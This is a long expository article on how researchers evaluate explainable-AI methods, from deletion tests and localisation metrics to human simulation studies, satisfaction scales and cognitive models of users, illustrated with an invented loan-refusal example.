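# How tests of human understanding shape research on explainable AI

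## Explanation methods, quality scores and tests of understanding

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways to help people understand machine learning models. These models are programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules written by a programmer. Large models combine millions of numbers to produce one output, and nobody can follow that calculation by reading it. Researchers therefore build explanation methods, which are procedures that give an account of why a model produced a particular output or how it works in general.

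Many of these methods approximate a finished model with something simpler. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that such approximations rarely capture all of a model's reasoning, and that different methods can disagree. An explanation can therefore fail by misdescribing the model. It can also describe the model correctly but teach the reader nothing, and researchers need different tests to detect these two failures.

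### Four ways to explain a loan decision

An invented example makes the main kinds of explanation easier to compare. A bank's model gives each loan application a refusal score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses any application that scores 0.5 or more. The score starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.40 if the applicant earns less than £45,000 a year, by 0.15 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and by 0.05 if the applicant owes more than £10,000. The form also records the number of years in the current job, which does not affect the score. Ruth earns £30,000, missed a payment, owes £12,000 and has held her job for four years. Her score is 0.80, so the bank refuses her. Real models seldom follow a rule this short, and the person who receives an explanation does not see the rule.

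A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. For Ruth, the numbers could be 0.40 for income, 0.15 for the missed payment, 0.05 for debt and 0 for years in the job. When the input is an image, the parts are pixels, and researchers usually draw the numbers as colours over the picture. Many papers call the resulting heat map a saliency map.

When nobody can read the model's rule, importance values have to come from experiments on the model. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers random parts of an image, records the model's score each time, and rates each pixel by the average score over the trials in which that pixel stayed visible. The importance of pixel λ is E[f(I⊙M) | M(λ) = 1], where I is the image, M is a random mask of ones and zeros, and f is the model's score for the masked image.

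The same procedure can be applied to Ruth's form by hiding each entry half the time and replacing it with the value of a typical approved applicant. The average score is 0.70 when her income is visible, 0.575 when the missed payment is visible, 0.525 for debt and 0.50 for years in the job. The order matches the bank's rule, but the numbers differ from the 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0 given above, so a reader needs to know how each method computes its attributions to compare their sizes across methods.

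A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would give a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, also use the example of a loan applicant, who learns that she was refused because her income was £30,000 and would have been offered the loan at £45,000. The ideal counterfactual, which they call the "closest possible world", changes the input as little as possible. With an income of £45,000, Ruth's score would fall to 0.40 and the bank would approve her loan. Clearing both her debt and her missed payment would lower the score only to 0.60, and the bank would still refuse.

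Wachter and colleagues add that the smallest change is not always the most useful, since some facts about a person are hard to alter, and that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than a single one. They wanted explanations that help a person contest a decision or get a better one next time, without disclosing the model's internal logic. The drawback is that Ruth learns one way to get approved but nothing about how the model treats missed payments.

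A prototype is a similar known case. In an example from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which describes the software toolkit AI Explainability 360, a loan officer checks the approval of an applicant named Alice by looking at similar applicants whom the bank also approved. A demonstration described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021) lists similar customers with their repayment outcomes and highlights the values that match. Ruth's prototype might be an earlier applicant who earned £31,000, had missed a payment and was refused. She would have to work out for herself which similarities mattered. Some models also use prototypes to make their predictions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built one that assigns each input to the class of the stored example it most resembles.

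A concept explanation describes a model using patterns in its internal activity that researchers find and people can name. The four entries on Ruth's form already have names, so concepts would add little there. But suppose the bank feeds a neural network a year of her transactions. Researchers might find a pattern that appears whenever wages arrive at irregular intervals, label it "irregular income", and measure how much it changes the score. For images, typical concepts are "fur" or "wheel".

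The best kind of explanation depends on who is asking. For one credit-approval case, *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) explains the decision to data scientists with rules, to loan officers with examples of similar customers, and to customers with the factors that would reverse it.

### Scores computed without participants

A functional metric is a score of explanation quality that a computer can calculate without human participants. These metrics most often target faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Papers also call this property "correctness" or "fidelity".

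The deletion test is based on the idea that if an explanation has found the inputs that matter, removing them should change the output quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the form most often used for images. The tester removes inputs from most to least important, according to the explanation, and records the model's score after each removal. Suppose explanation A ranks Ruth's entries as income, missed payment, debt, years in job, and explanation B ranks them in the reverse order. In this example, removing an entry means replacing it with a typical approved applicant's value.

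| Entries removed | Refusal score, order A | Refusal score, order B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve of score against the fraction of inputs removed. Each step removes a quarter of the inputs, so the area is the sum of the averages of neighbouring scores, divided by four. For A that gives (0.60 + 0.325 + 0.225 + 0.20) / 4, or about 0.34, and for B about 0.66. A smaller area is better, so A does better than B on this test. An insertion test adds inputs to an empty or blurred starting point instead, and a larger area is better. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) applies both tests to models that find objects in pictures, by measuring how closely the output for the partly covered image resembles the original detection.

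The result depends heavily on what replaces a removed input. If the tester enters zero for Ruth's income, the model still treats her as someone who earns less than £45,000, so the score stays at 0.80 and the most important entry looks irrelevant. Hase and Bansal note that no value of a variable in a table is meaningless, and they average the model's output over the values that the other entries make plausible. For images, Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch added to a plain canvas, which a classifier may label a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred picture. In the deletion test, they fill removed regions with a constant value, because a good classifier can infer what lies behind a small blur.

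Deletion and insertion can also favour different methods. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion rewards sharp heat maps and insertion rewards spread-out ones. This explains why, in the paper's own comparison, RISE did best on insertion and the paper's new method did best on deletion. Researchers who call one method the most faithful therefore need to name the test they used.

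Localisation metrics compare the explanation with a known answer. In the pointing game, an explanation of an image scores a hit if its most important pixel lies inside a box that a person drew around the object, and the final figure is the proportion of hits. Other localisation metrics measure how much the explanation overlaps with the known answer. Three of Ruth's entries affect her score. An explanation that highlights income and years in the job has a precision of 1/2, because only one of those two entries affects the score, and a recall of 1/3, because it found one of the three that do. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes the correctness and completeness of explanations by analogy with precision and recall. The known answer has to be chosen with care, because Ruth's refusal, unlike her score,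 depends on income alone, and against that answer the same explanation has a recall of 1.

Petsiuk and colleagues object to using human-drawn boxes as the correct answer when scoring heat maps. A model may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, and a heat map that correctly highlights the road would score lower. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating artificial data in which they decide which features matter. But Baer and colleagues observe that high accuracy on such data does not prove that the model relies on the intended features.

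The argument about the car and the road is also the main defence of functional metrics. People tend to rate heat maps higher when they match human ideas about the picture, whereas a deletion test measures only what the model responds to and takes far less time. This argument is strong for faithfulness but does not extend to understanding, because explanation A scores 0.34 whether or not Ruth can make sense of it.

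### Testing explanations on people

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) divided evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, or a shortened form of it. For example, loan officers would review actual files, and researchers would count how many faulty decisions the officers caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help people do the task. This type of evaluation provides the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive.

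Human-grounded evaluation still tests people, but on a simpler task. For example, members of the public might predict the bank's decisions on invented applications. This is called a proxy task because it stands in for the real use of the explanation, and its value depends on how closely it resembles that use.

Functionally-grounded evaluation, which includes the deletion test, involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model or measure being used. They also allow it for methods at an early stage and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Researchers often skip the validation, and studies with people remain comparatively rare.

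Two of the human-grounded tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim list recur throughout later research. Both measure simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's outputs. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on a new input. For example, a participant might see an applicant who earns £38,000, has no missed payments and owes nothing, and predict the bank's decision. The model gives 0.60, so the right answer is refusal, even if the participant would have lent the money. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input with its output and predicts the output after the input changes. For example, a participant might learn that the bank refused Ruth and predict what it would have decided if she had not missed a payment. Her score would have fallen to 0.65, and the bank would still have refused her.

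That version of counterfactual simulation comes from Hase and Bansal. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed asking participants what must change to get a desired output, which for Ruth means finding the £45,000. Hase and Bansal switched to prediction because it is easier to run with many examples. The two versions require different reasoning, and a counterfactual explanation of Ruth's refusal would contain the answer to the original one.

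High accuracy in either test does not prove that the explanations helped, since people also learn from seeing examples of what the model does. The contribution of the explanations is the gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose a participant studies some past decisions, then predicts 32 new ones and gets 20 right, or 62.5%. She then studies the same past decisions with explanations attached and predicts the same 32 again. She gets 24 right, or 75%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. If half the applications are refusals, guessing would get about 50% right, so an experimenter who looked only at the final 75% would credit the explanations with a gain of 25 points, twice the real one. Four extra correct answers from one person could easily be due to luck or practice, which is why studies pool many participants and report a margin of uncertainty.

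Test items also need to be designed so that participants can't score well without understanding the model. Some explanations state the model's output, so a participant who sees one beside the item can copy it. Participants can also ignore the model and guess the true answer, here whether the applicant would repay, which works if the model is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained examples separate from the test items in forward simulation, and chose items on which the model was wrong as often as right.

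### Asking people whether they understand

Rating scales are quicker than simulation tests. They measure how well people say they understand the model (perceived understanding), while simulation tests measure what people can do with what they have learned (demonstrated understanding).

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed the widely known Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The version published in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) has seven statements, each rated from 1 to 5. They cover whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for the user's goals. They also cover whether the user knows from the explanation how the system works, and whether it shows how to use the system and how accurate the system is. A separate Goodness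 Checklist rephrases nearly the same items as yes-or-no questions, which independent researchers answer without reference to any particular user.

Hoffman and colleagues checked the draft scale with 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers, who judged whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary. One item, about irrelevant details, confused many of them and was dropped. The items were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86, where 1 is perfect consistency). Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately poor explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation, and gave the good ones higher marks. This last step is weak evidence, because the group was very small and the reported average for good explanations, 42.75, exceeds the maximum of 40 on the eight-item scale of 2018.

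Even a good scale of this kind measures only how satisfied people feel. *Measures for explainable AI* itself cautions that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed, and that they sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Ruth could give the counterfactual explanation full marks while wrongly believing that missed payments don't affect her score. Adding questions may not help. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated 30 scenarios on qualities such as feasibility, completeness and trust, and most of the ratings rose and fell together, possibly because respondents were giving one overall impression several times.

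### Why understanding has no single measure

Researchers do not agree on what understanding is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes an unsettled debate among philosophers and says that understanding why a model produced one output may differ from understanding the model as a whole. Speith and colleagues proposed a practical way around this problem, which *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts. Under their proposal, a person understands something about a system if they have one or more of the abilities that go with understanding. These abilities fall into six groups, listed roughly from least to most demanding.

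| Ability | What it means for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Reading a score of 0.80 as a refusal |
| Assessing, which includes spotting errors | Noticing that someone entered Ruth's monthly pay as her yearly pay |
| Predicting | Saying what the bank will decide about a new applicant |
| Intervening | Finding a change that turns a refusal into an approval |
| Explaining, which includes stating the rule | Saying which entries raise the score, and by how much |
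| Designing | Specifying a model that meets set standards of accuracy and fairness |

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a loan officer might notice that the bank refuses people in junior posts. Because most junior posts pay less than £45,000, she would predict most decisions correctly. But she would state the wrong rule, and if she advised Ruth to ask for a more senior job title at the same pay, the advice would fail. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, some participants likewise predicted a simulated AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

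One objection to the abilities account is that a person might recite an explanation without grasping it, or guess correctly by luck. Better tests can deal with much of this, for instance by having people rephrase the explanation or make predictions across a range of changed cases. Another objection is that abilities are only outward signs of understanding. Baer and colleagues accept a version of this, treating successful prediction as evidence of understanding without claiming that any one ability captures all of it. A careful report of a test would therefore say which ability it measured. Performance at work must also be measured separately. Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, relay an argument that neither ratings nor tests of a user's mental model predict well how much explanations help a human-AI team.

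### From a test result to a better explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the three levels of evaluation to inform one another, and the following cases show how they can. Each starts with a claim that a method helps people understand a model, or that a high score on a functional metric indicates that it does. Researchers test the claim on people or on a stand-in for them, use the result to change the explanation, the metric or the test, and then test whether the change worked.

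A team might claim that feature attributions help officers understand the loan model's refusals, then run a counterfactual simulation test and find a gain close to zero. The team might learn from the officers' comments that many thought an attribution of 0.15 for a missed payment was large enough to flip a decision. It could then mark the 0.5 threshold on the display and repeat the test with new participants, since the first group already knows the model. Without those comments, the team would have little evidence of why the gain was close to zero. The attributions might be wrong, the officers might be unable to read them, or the test might call for an ability that attributions do not support.

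## Transparent models with few features

The bank's rule for Ruth's loan has a starting score and three conditions, so anyone who saw it could work out her refusal by hand. Many researchers try to build models like this, which need no separate explanation because people can read the model itself. A common approach is sparsity, which limits how many features, rules or other parts a model uses. Software can count these parts, so sparsity is a functional metric, and training can penalise each extra part to keep the model small. Researchers use sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, assuming that people understand a model when it is small and they can see how it works.

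### Predicting apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its predicted price, which made four versions.

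The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The eight-feature model kept those weights and also used the numbers of bedrooms and rooms, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. All participants saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

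The first experiment split 1,250 people at random among the four versions and a fifth group that had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants priced twelve new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated two quantities from these answers:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|

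deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own price estimate|

A small simulation error means that a person can predict the model's output, and a small deviation means that they followed its advice. Following the advice was sensible for the ten ordinary apartments because the model was more accurate than the participants. The model badly overpriced the last two, so a large deviation was better for those.

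People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output most accurately. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. The common assumption therefore held for forward simulation, but only when the model was both small and visible.

People who saw the weights of a two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with hidden weights, although they reported slightly more confidence in their model (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale). Having any model improved people's price estimates for ordinary apartments, but on average they would have done better still if they had copied the model's predictions.

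The results for large mistakes contradicted the assumption. Both models added a fixed amount per bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had. The more extreme test was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, where the bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the prediction and the floor area only $726,000. People who could see the weights corrected this inflated price less than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the prediction, but people with no model priced it more accurately than people with one.

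New York's unusual prices might have confused participants, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. The results for simulation, following advice and the three-bathroom apartment were the same, but the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

### Why visible weights can hide a mistake

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they knew that a model existed, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

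weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. This measure again showed no significant difference between the small visible model and the large hidden one. But people who saw the model's weights were now no worse than the others at correcting its large mistakes.

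The researchers had two possible explanations. One was anchoring, in which a number already in view pulls later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction while they set their own price. People who knew the weights guessed the inflated prediction well, so they had a high number in front of them. People who did not know the weights often assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed lower. The other was information overload. People busy with the weights might overlook the apartment itself.

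The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, removed the guess. Half the participants saw a red warning that certain apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated predictions, so anchoring on their own guess cannot fully explain the effect. With the warning, estimates improved and did not differ significantly between people who saw the weights and people who didn't.

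This fits the idea that the weights drew attention away from the apartment, as does the third experiment, where people had studied each apartment before any weights appeared. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody measured what participants looked at, and the message pointed directly to the facts that needed correcting. "Overload" may be too strong a word for a display with two weights.

There are still good reasons to show people how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. Someone with time to inspect a visible model can find a weakness that a person pricing one apartment after another will miss. The researchers suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, collecting the user's own estimate first, and warning about unusual inputs. The experimenters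 already knew which apartments were odd, but a working system would need a way to detect unusual inputs.

### Choosing a model by how quickly people can follow it

The apartment experiments compared finished models. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's performance to choose the model in the first place. They looked for the model M that maximises

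p(X | M) × p(M)

where X is the data. The first factor is high when the model's accuracy passes a set threshold. The second, which researchers usually replace with a count of the model's parts, depends here on how fast people can do forward simulation with the model in front of them. For each input x, the score is

score(x, M) = longest time allowed − average time people take to predict M's output on x

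and p(M) is proportional to the average score over many inputs. With a limit of 60 seconds, for example, a model that people follow in 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes them 35 seconds scores 25. Anything slower than the limit scores zero.

Testing every candidate on people would cost too much, so the search works in stages. A computer trains hundreds of decision trees, which are models that reach an output through a series of questions about the input, and discards those that are not accurate enough. People then answer eight questions about one tree. From their times, a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates how long people would need for each untested tree, on the assumption that trees which rely on similar features take similar times. The next tree to test is the one with the lowest value of

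estimated time − κ × uncertainty of the estimate

With κ set to 1, as in the study, a tree with an estimate of 25 seconds and an uncertainty of 8 comes before one with an estimate of 20 and an uncertainty of 1, because 17 (25 − 8) is less than 19 (20 − 1). This rule lets the search try trees that might be fast as well as those that probably are. The researchers ran ten rounds for each dataset.

They also tested whether one measure of size would have been enough by comparing four: the number of nodes (the questions and end points in a tree), the average number of steps from the top of the tree to an answer, the average number of different features along that path, and the number of features in the whole tree. In simulations, the best model by one measure could rank far down by another. Calculating the right measure on a few inputs often led to a better choice than calculating the wrong one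 on many. This supports asking people about a few cases instead of optimising a convenient measure.

With human participants, the search settled on the decision tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for predicting whether a mushroom is edible, but on the one with the fewest features for predicting from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Response times fell as the searches went on, and practice seemed to explain only part of the drop, since one person who repeated the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

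These human results are suggestive at best. Nine machine learning students and postdoctoral researchers were tested on the mushroom data and seven on the census data, and the differences were not statistically significant. A pilot with online workers produced answers so varied that a full search would have cost about $1,000. The score also measures only speed at forward simulation, and the apartment experiments cast doubt on whether a model chosen this way would help people notice its errors. However, the computer simulations also support the argument against a single measure of size, and Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

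### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Designers who penalise complexity during training need to know which kinds make a model harder to use. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied this with rule sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. In one example from a longer report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), an alien wants dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm.

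Participants predicted the recommendation, checked a suggested one, or said whether a suggestion would become right or wrong if one fact changed. The researchers varied the length of the rule set, how often relevant terms appeared in it, and the number of new concepts that combined several conditions. In some rule sets they named a concept and defined it on a separate line, while in others they wrote out its conditions wherever they applied.

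| Change to the rule set | Approximate effect on response time |
|---|---|
| More new concepts (from 1 to 5) | Up to 20 seconds longer |
| More or longer rules | Up to 10 seconds longer |
| More repetition of relevant terms | A few seconds at most |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect for both food and medicine, length for only one of them, and repetition for neither. Some designers had been penalising overlap between rules, which amounts to penalising repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers focus on length and on how a model introduces concepts.

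The researchers had expected named concepts to save time, since psychologists have found that people remember grouped items more easily. Instead, people answered about 13 seconds faster for medicine and 8 seconds faster for food when the conditions were written out in full. In earlier experiments reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), the differences were about 12 and 15 seconds, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. A shorter rule can therefore take longer to use if the reader has to look up a definition. Names that people already know or use often might still help, but neither set of experiments shows whether they do.

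None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. Of the 900 people recruited, 367 remained in the analysis, and most of the others were excluded for failing the practice questions. The results therefore describe how fast people who are already fairly good at this kind of logic can apply rules in front of them.

### Modelling the person who reads the explanation

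Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, looked more closely at how people reason with such displays. They trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, from six attributes each. They approximated each network with weights, as in the apartment study, or with a decision tree, which they call rules. On the test items, these explanations agreed with the network 90% of the time.

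In the main study, 340 online participants learned from weights, rules, or a mixture. The simpler versions had three weighted attributes or a tree two questions deep, and the more complex versions had six attributes or a tree three questions deep. Each person did 40 trials of forward simulation and then 40 in which they changed one attribute to try to reverse the network's output, as in Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task. People could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

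When participants had to remember the explanation instead of seeing it on screen, forward accuracy with rules fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Accuracy with weights did not fall significantly. With the explanation on screen, accuracy for mushrooms was higher with rules than with weights (78.7% against 65.6%), but from memory, accuracy for wine was higher with weights (72.3% against 63.9%). Participants also made more successful changes for wine with weights than with rules (43.6% against 26.8%). Results for the simpler and more complex versions did not differ significantly, so the number of attributes was a poor predictor of performance. The study had no group that never saw an explanation, and participants received feedback on their forward predictions, so these figures do not show how much the explanations contributed.

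To explain the pattern, Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of the user's reasoning. They first asked 24 students to think aloud and identified seven strategies. When using weights, for instance, some students multiplied roughly, while others judged by eye which attributes were high and in which direction each one moved the result. When using rules, they followed the tree from the top. When asked to reverse an output, some repeated a change they had made earlier.

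CoXAM simulates these strategies together with a memory in which facts are easier to recall if the person has used them often or recently. It chooses between strategies by weighing accuracy against effort:

value = probability of success − γ × expected time

Here γ is how much each second counts against a strategy for that person. In the mixed condition for wine, CoXAM estimated that following the tree took 9.1 seconds and judging weights by eye took 11.1. If γ is 0.01, the extra two seconds count as much as two percentage points of accuracy, so the faster strategy can be the better choice even if it is slightly less accurate.

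CoXAM's average accuracies for forward simulation in the 12 combinations of data, explanation type and visibility correlated with the human averages at 0.91 and differed from them by about 1.8 percentage points. For the counterfactual task, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical difference was 5.5 points. CoXAM also fitted individual answers better than simpler programs, such as one that copied the decision tree with occasional errors, but on the mushroom data with rule explanations this advantage disappeared after a penalty for its extra settings. The researchers had tuned several settings to each participant's answers, so the close match does not show that CoXAM can predict how new people will respond to a new explanation.

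A cognitive model can suggest why an explanation is hard to use, which a count of features cannot. The weights for wine and mushrooms covered the same number of attributes, but in CoXAM's simulations judging by eye worked better for wine (73.3% against 48.1% for rough multiplication), while multiplication worked better for mushrooms (62.7% against 52.8%). The researchers attribute this to the larger numbers in the wine data, which make mental arithmetic harder. A designer could teach people to judge wine by eye without removing any attributes. For rules, the simulations suggest that memory is the main difficulty.

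Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to find likely problems before a study, then testing any changes on people. Because CoXAM can simulate only the strategies built into it, and those came from undergraduates at one university, the researchers advise observing the intended users first.

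## LIME, Anchors and prototypes in prediction tests

People could see the apartment models and the alien rule sets in full. A neural network that classifies film reviews is far too large for that, so researchers usually explain its outputs one at a time, hoping that someone who studies a few explained outputs can then predict new ones. Hase and Bansal tested whether people could do this with five explanation methods, including LIME, Anchors and a prototype model.

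### A linear model around one input

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, since it needs only the classifier's outputs. The software makes thousands of altered copies of one input, for example by removing random words from a review, and records the output for each copy. It then fits a linear model g to those outputs by minimising

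sum over all copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the original model's output for the copy and g(z) is the linear model's estimate of it. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original input grows. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37 and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02, so the fit depends mostly on copies close to the original. A cap on the number of words or features keeps the result short. The reader sees the linear model's weights as feature attributions.

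For Ruth's loan, LIME could make the copies by replacing some of her entries with those of a typical approved applicant. A linear model can match the bank's rule exactly, with weights equal to the amounts the rule adds for each condition. But if the bank counted missed payments only against people with low incomes, no single weight for missed payments would fit every copy, and LIME would report a compromise weight.

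Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They consider LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME can still reveal serious faults. One classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host".

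### A rule that almost fixes the output

Readers of a linear explanation cannot tell which other inputs it applies to. If LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a review that contains "not bad", a reader might expect "not" to have the same effect in a review that contains "not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, addressed this problem with if-then rules. A rule A is an anchor for an input x if x satisfies it and

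P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A) ≥ 0.95

where z is an altered copy of x. In other words, the output stays the same at least 95% of the time as long as the rule holds, whatever happens to the rest of the input. The search starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. Among the rules that reach the threshold, it chooses the one that applies to the most copies.

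"Earns less than £45,000" is an anchor for Ruth's refusal because her income is enough for the bank to refuse her, whatever else is on the form. A loan officer could use the rule to predict the refusal of anyone else who earns less than that, but not the outcome for people who earn more. Anchors can also become too narrow to be useful when an output could easily have been different. In one set of income records, a model gave one person a probability of only 0.57 of earning above $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of the person's twelve attributes.

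### Classification by similarity

LIME and Anchors explain a finished model, while a prototype model makes its predictions by comparing inputs with stored examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes one that identifies bird species from photographs. It learns ten prototypes for each species, each corresponding to a patch of a training image, such as a bird's head. The model measures how closely any patch of a new photograph matches each prototype, then adds up the weighted similarities. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.954 to a prototype of its own species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

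Hase and Bansal adapted the idea to text and tables, with whole inputs as prototypes. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two inputs is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between their lists. If d² is 0.5 between Ruth and the nearest refused applicant, and 1.2 between Ruth and the nearest approved one, the similarities are 0.61 and 0.30, so the model refuses her. The reader sees the nearest prototype and up to six features that contributed to the match. The model uses this comparison to make its prediction, but similarity depends on the numbers the network produces, and the reader may not see why two cases match.

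### Weaknesses of earlier simulation tests

Before 2020, researchers had already asked people to predict models' outputs with the help of explanations. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) had online workers guess a classifier's output from a text with its influential words highlighted. The results correlated moderately with automatic scores based on deleting words. But *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) points out that the workers had no training on the model and that its outputs mostly matched human judgement, so they could succeed by deciding for themselves whether the text was positive.

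*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people could predict the answers of a system that answers questions about photographs. Each of 280 online workers practised on 50 photographs and then predicted the system's answers for 50 more. Workers who saw the system's answer after each practice guess later predicted its exact answers 51.11% of the time, compared with 21.27% for workers who received no feedback. Those given feedback had learned, for instance, that the system tended to answer "no" when asked whether it was raining. Adding heat maps or the system's confidence in its top answers made no significant difference.

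So people had learned a lot from the examples alone. Hase and Bansal criticise earlier studies for lacking a baseline in which people saw the same examples without explanations, and for testing people's predictions on the same items that were explained. This criticism is only partly fair to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who included groups that received feedback but no explanations, and also tried showing explanations only during practice.

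The *Anchors* paper reports a test with 26 students. Participants could answer "I don't know", and precision was the share of correct answers among the predictions they made. On the income data, precision was 100% after one anchor, 68.3% after one LIME explanation and 54.8% with no explanation. But participants made predictions for only 43.1% of the items after an anchor, 89.2% after LIME and 79.6% with no explanation. Multiplying these averages suggests that they predicted roughly 43% of all items correctly with anchors, 61% with LIME and 44% with no explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues have a good reason to value precision, since a person who is confident but often wrong does not understand the model. But a measure that ignores unanswered items favours explanations that apply to few cases.

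### Four controls for a fair test

Hase and Bansal combined four controls, one of which was to keep the explained examples separate from the test items, because some explanations, including LIME's, reveal the model's output. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples and then predicted the outputs for other inputs. In counterfactual simulation, the explanations covered only the original inputs.

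They also measured each participant's accuracy before and after the explanations appeared, using the same learning examples and test items, which provided the missing baseline. Because the order was always the same, practice or tiredness could still affect the difference. But a large benefit from practice would have raised accuracy for every method, and most changes were small.

The third control was to include equal numbers of the model's correct and incorrect predictions. The review classifier was 80.93% accurate, so someone who always recognised the true sentiment would correctly predict its output about 81% of the time on ordinary reviews, but only 50% of the time on the balanced set. In counterfactual simulation, the alteration changed the model's output half the time, so always answering "no change" would also be right only 50% of the time.

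Finally, participants had to predict every item. A narrow rule could no longer look better because people skipped the cases it did not cover.

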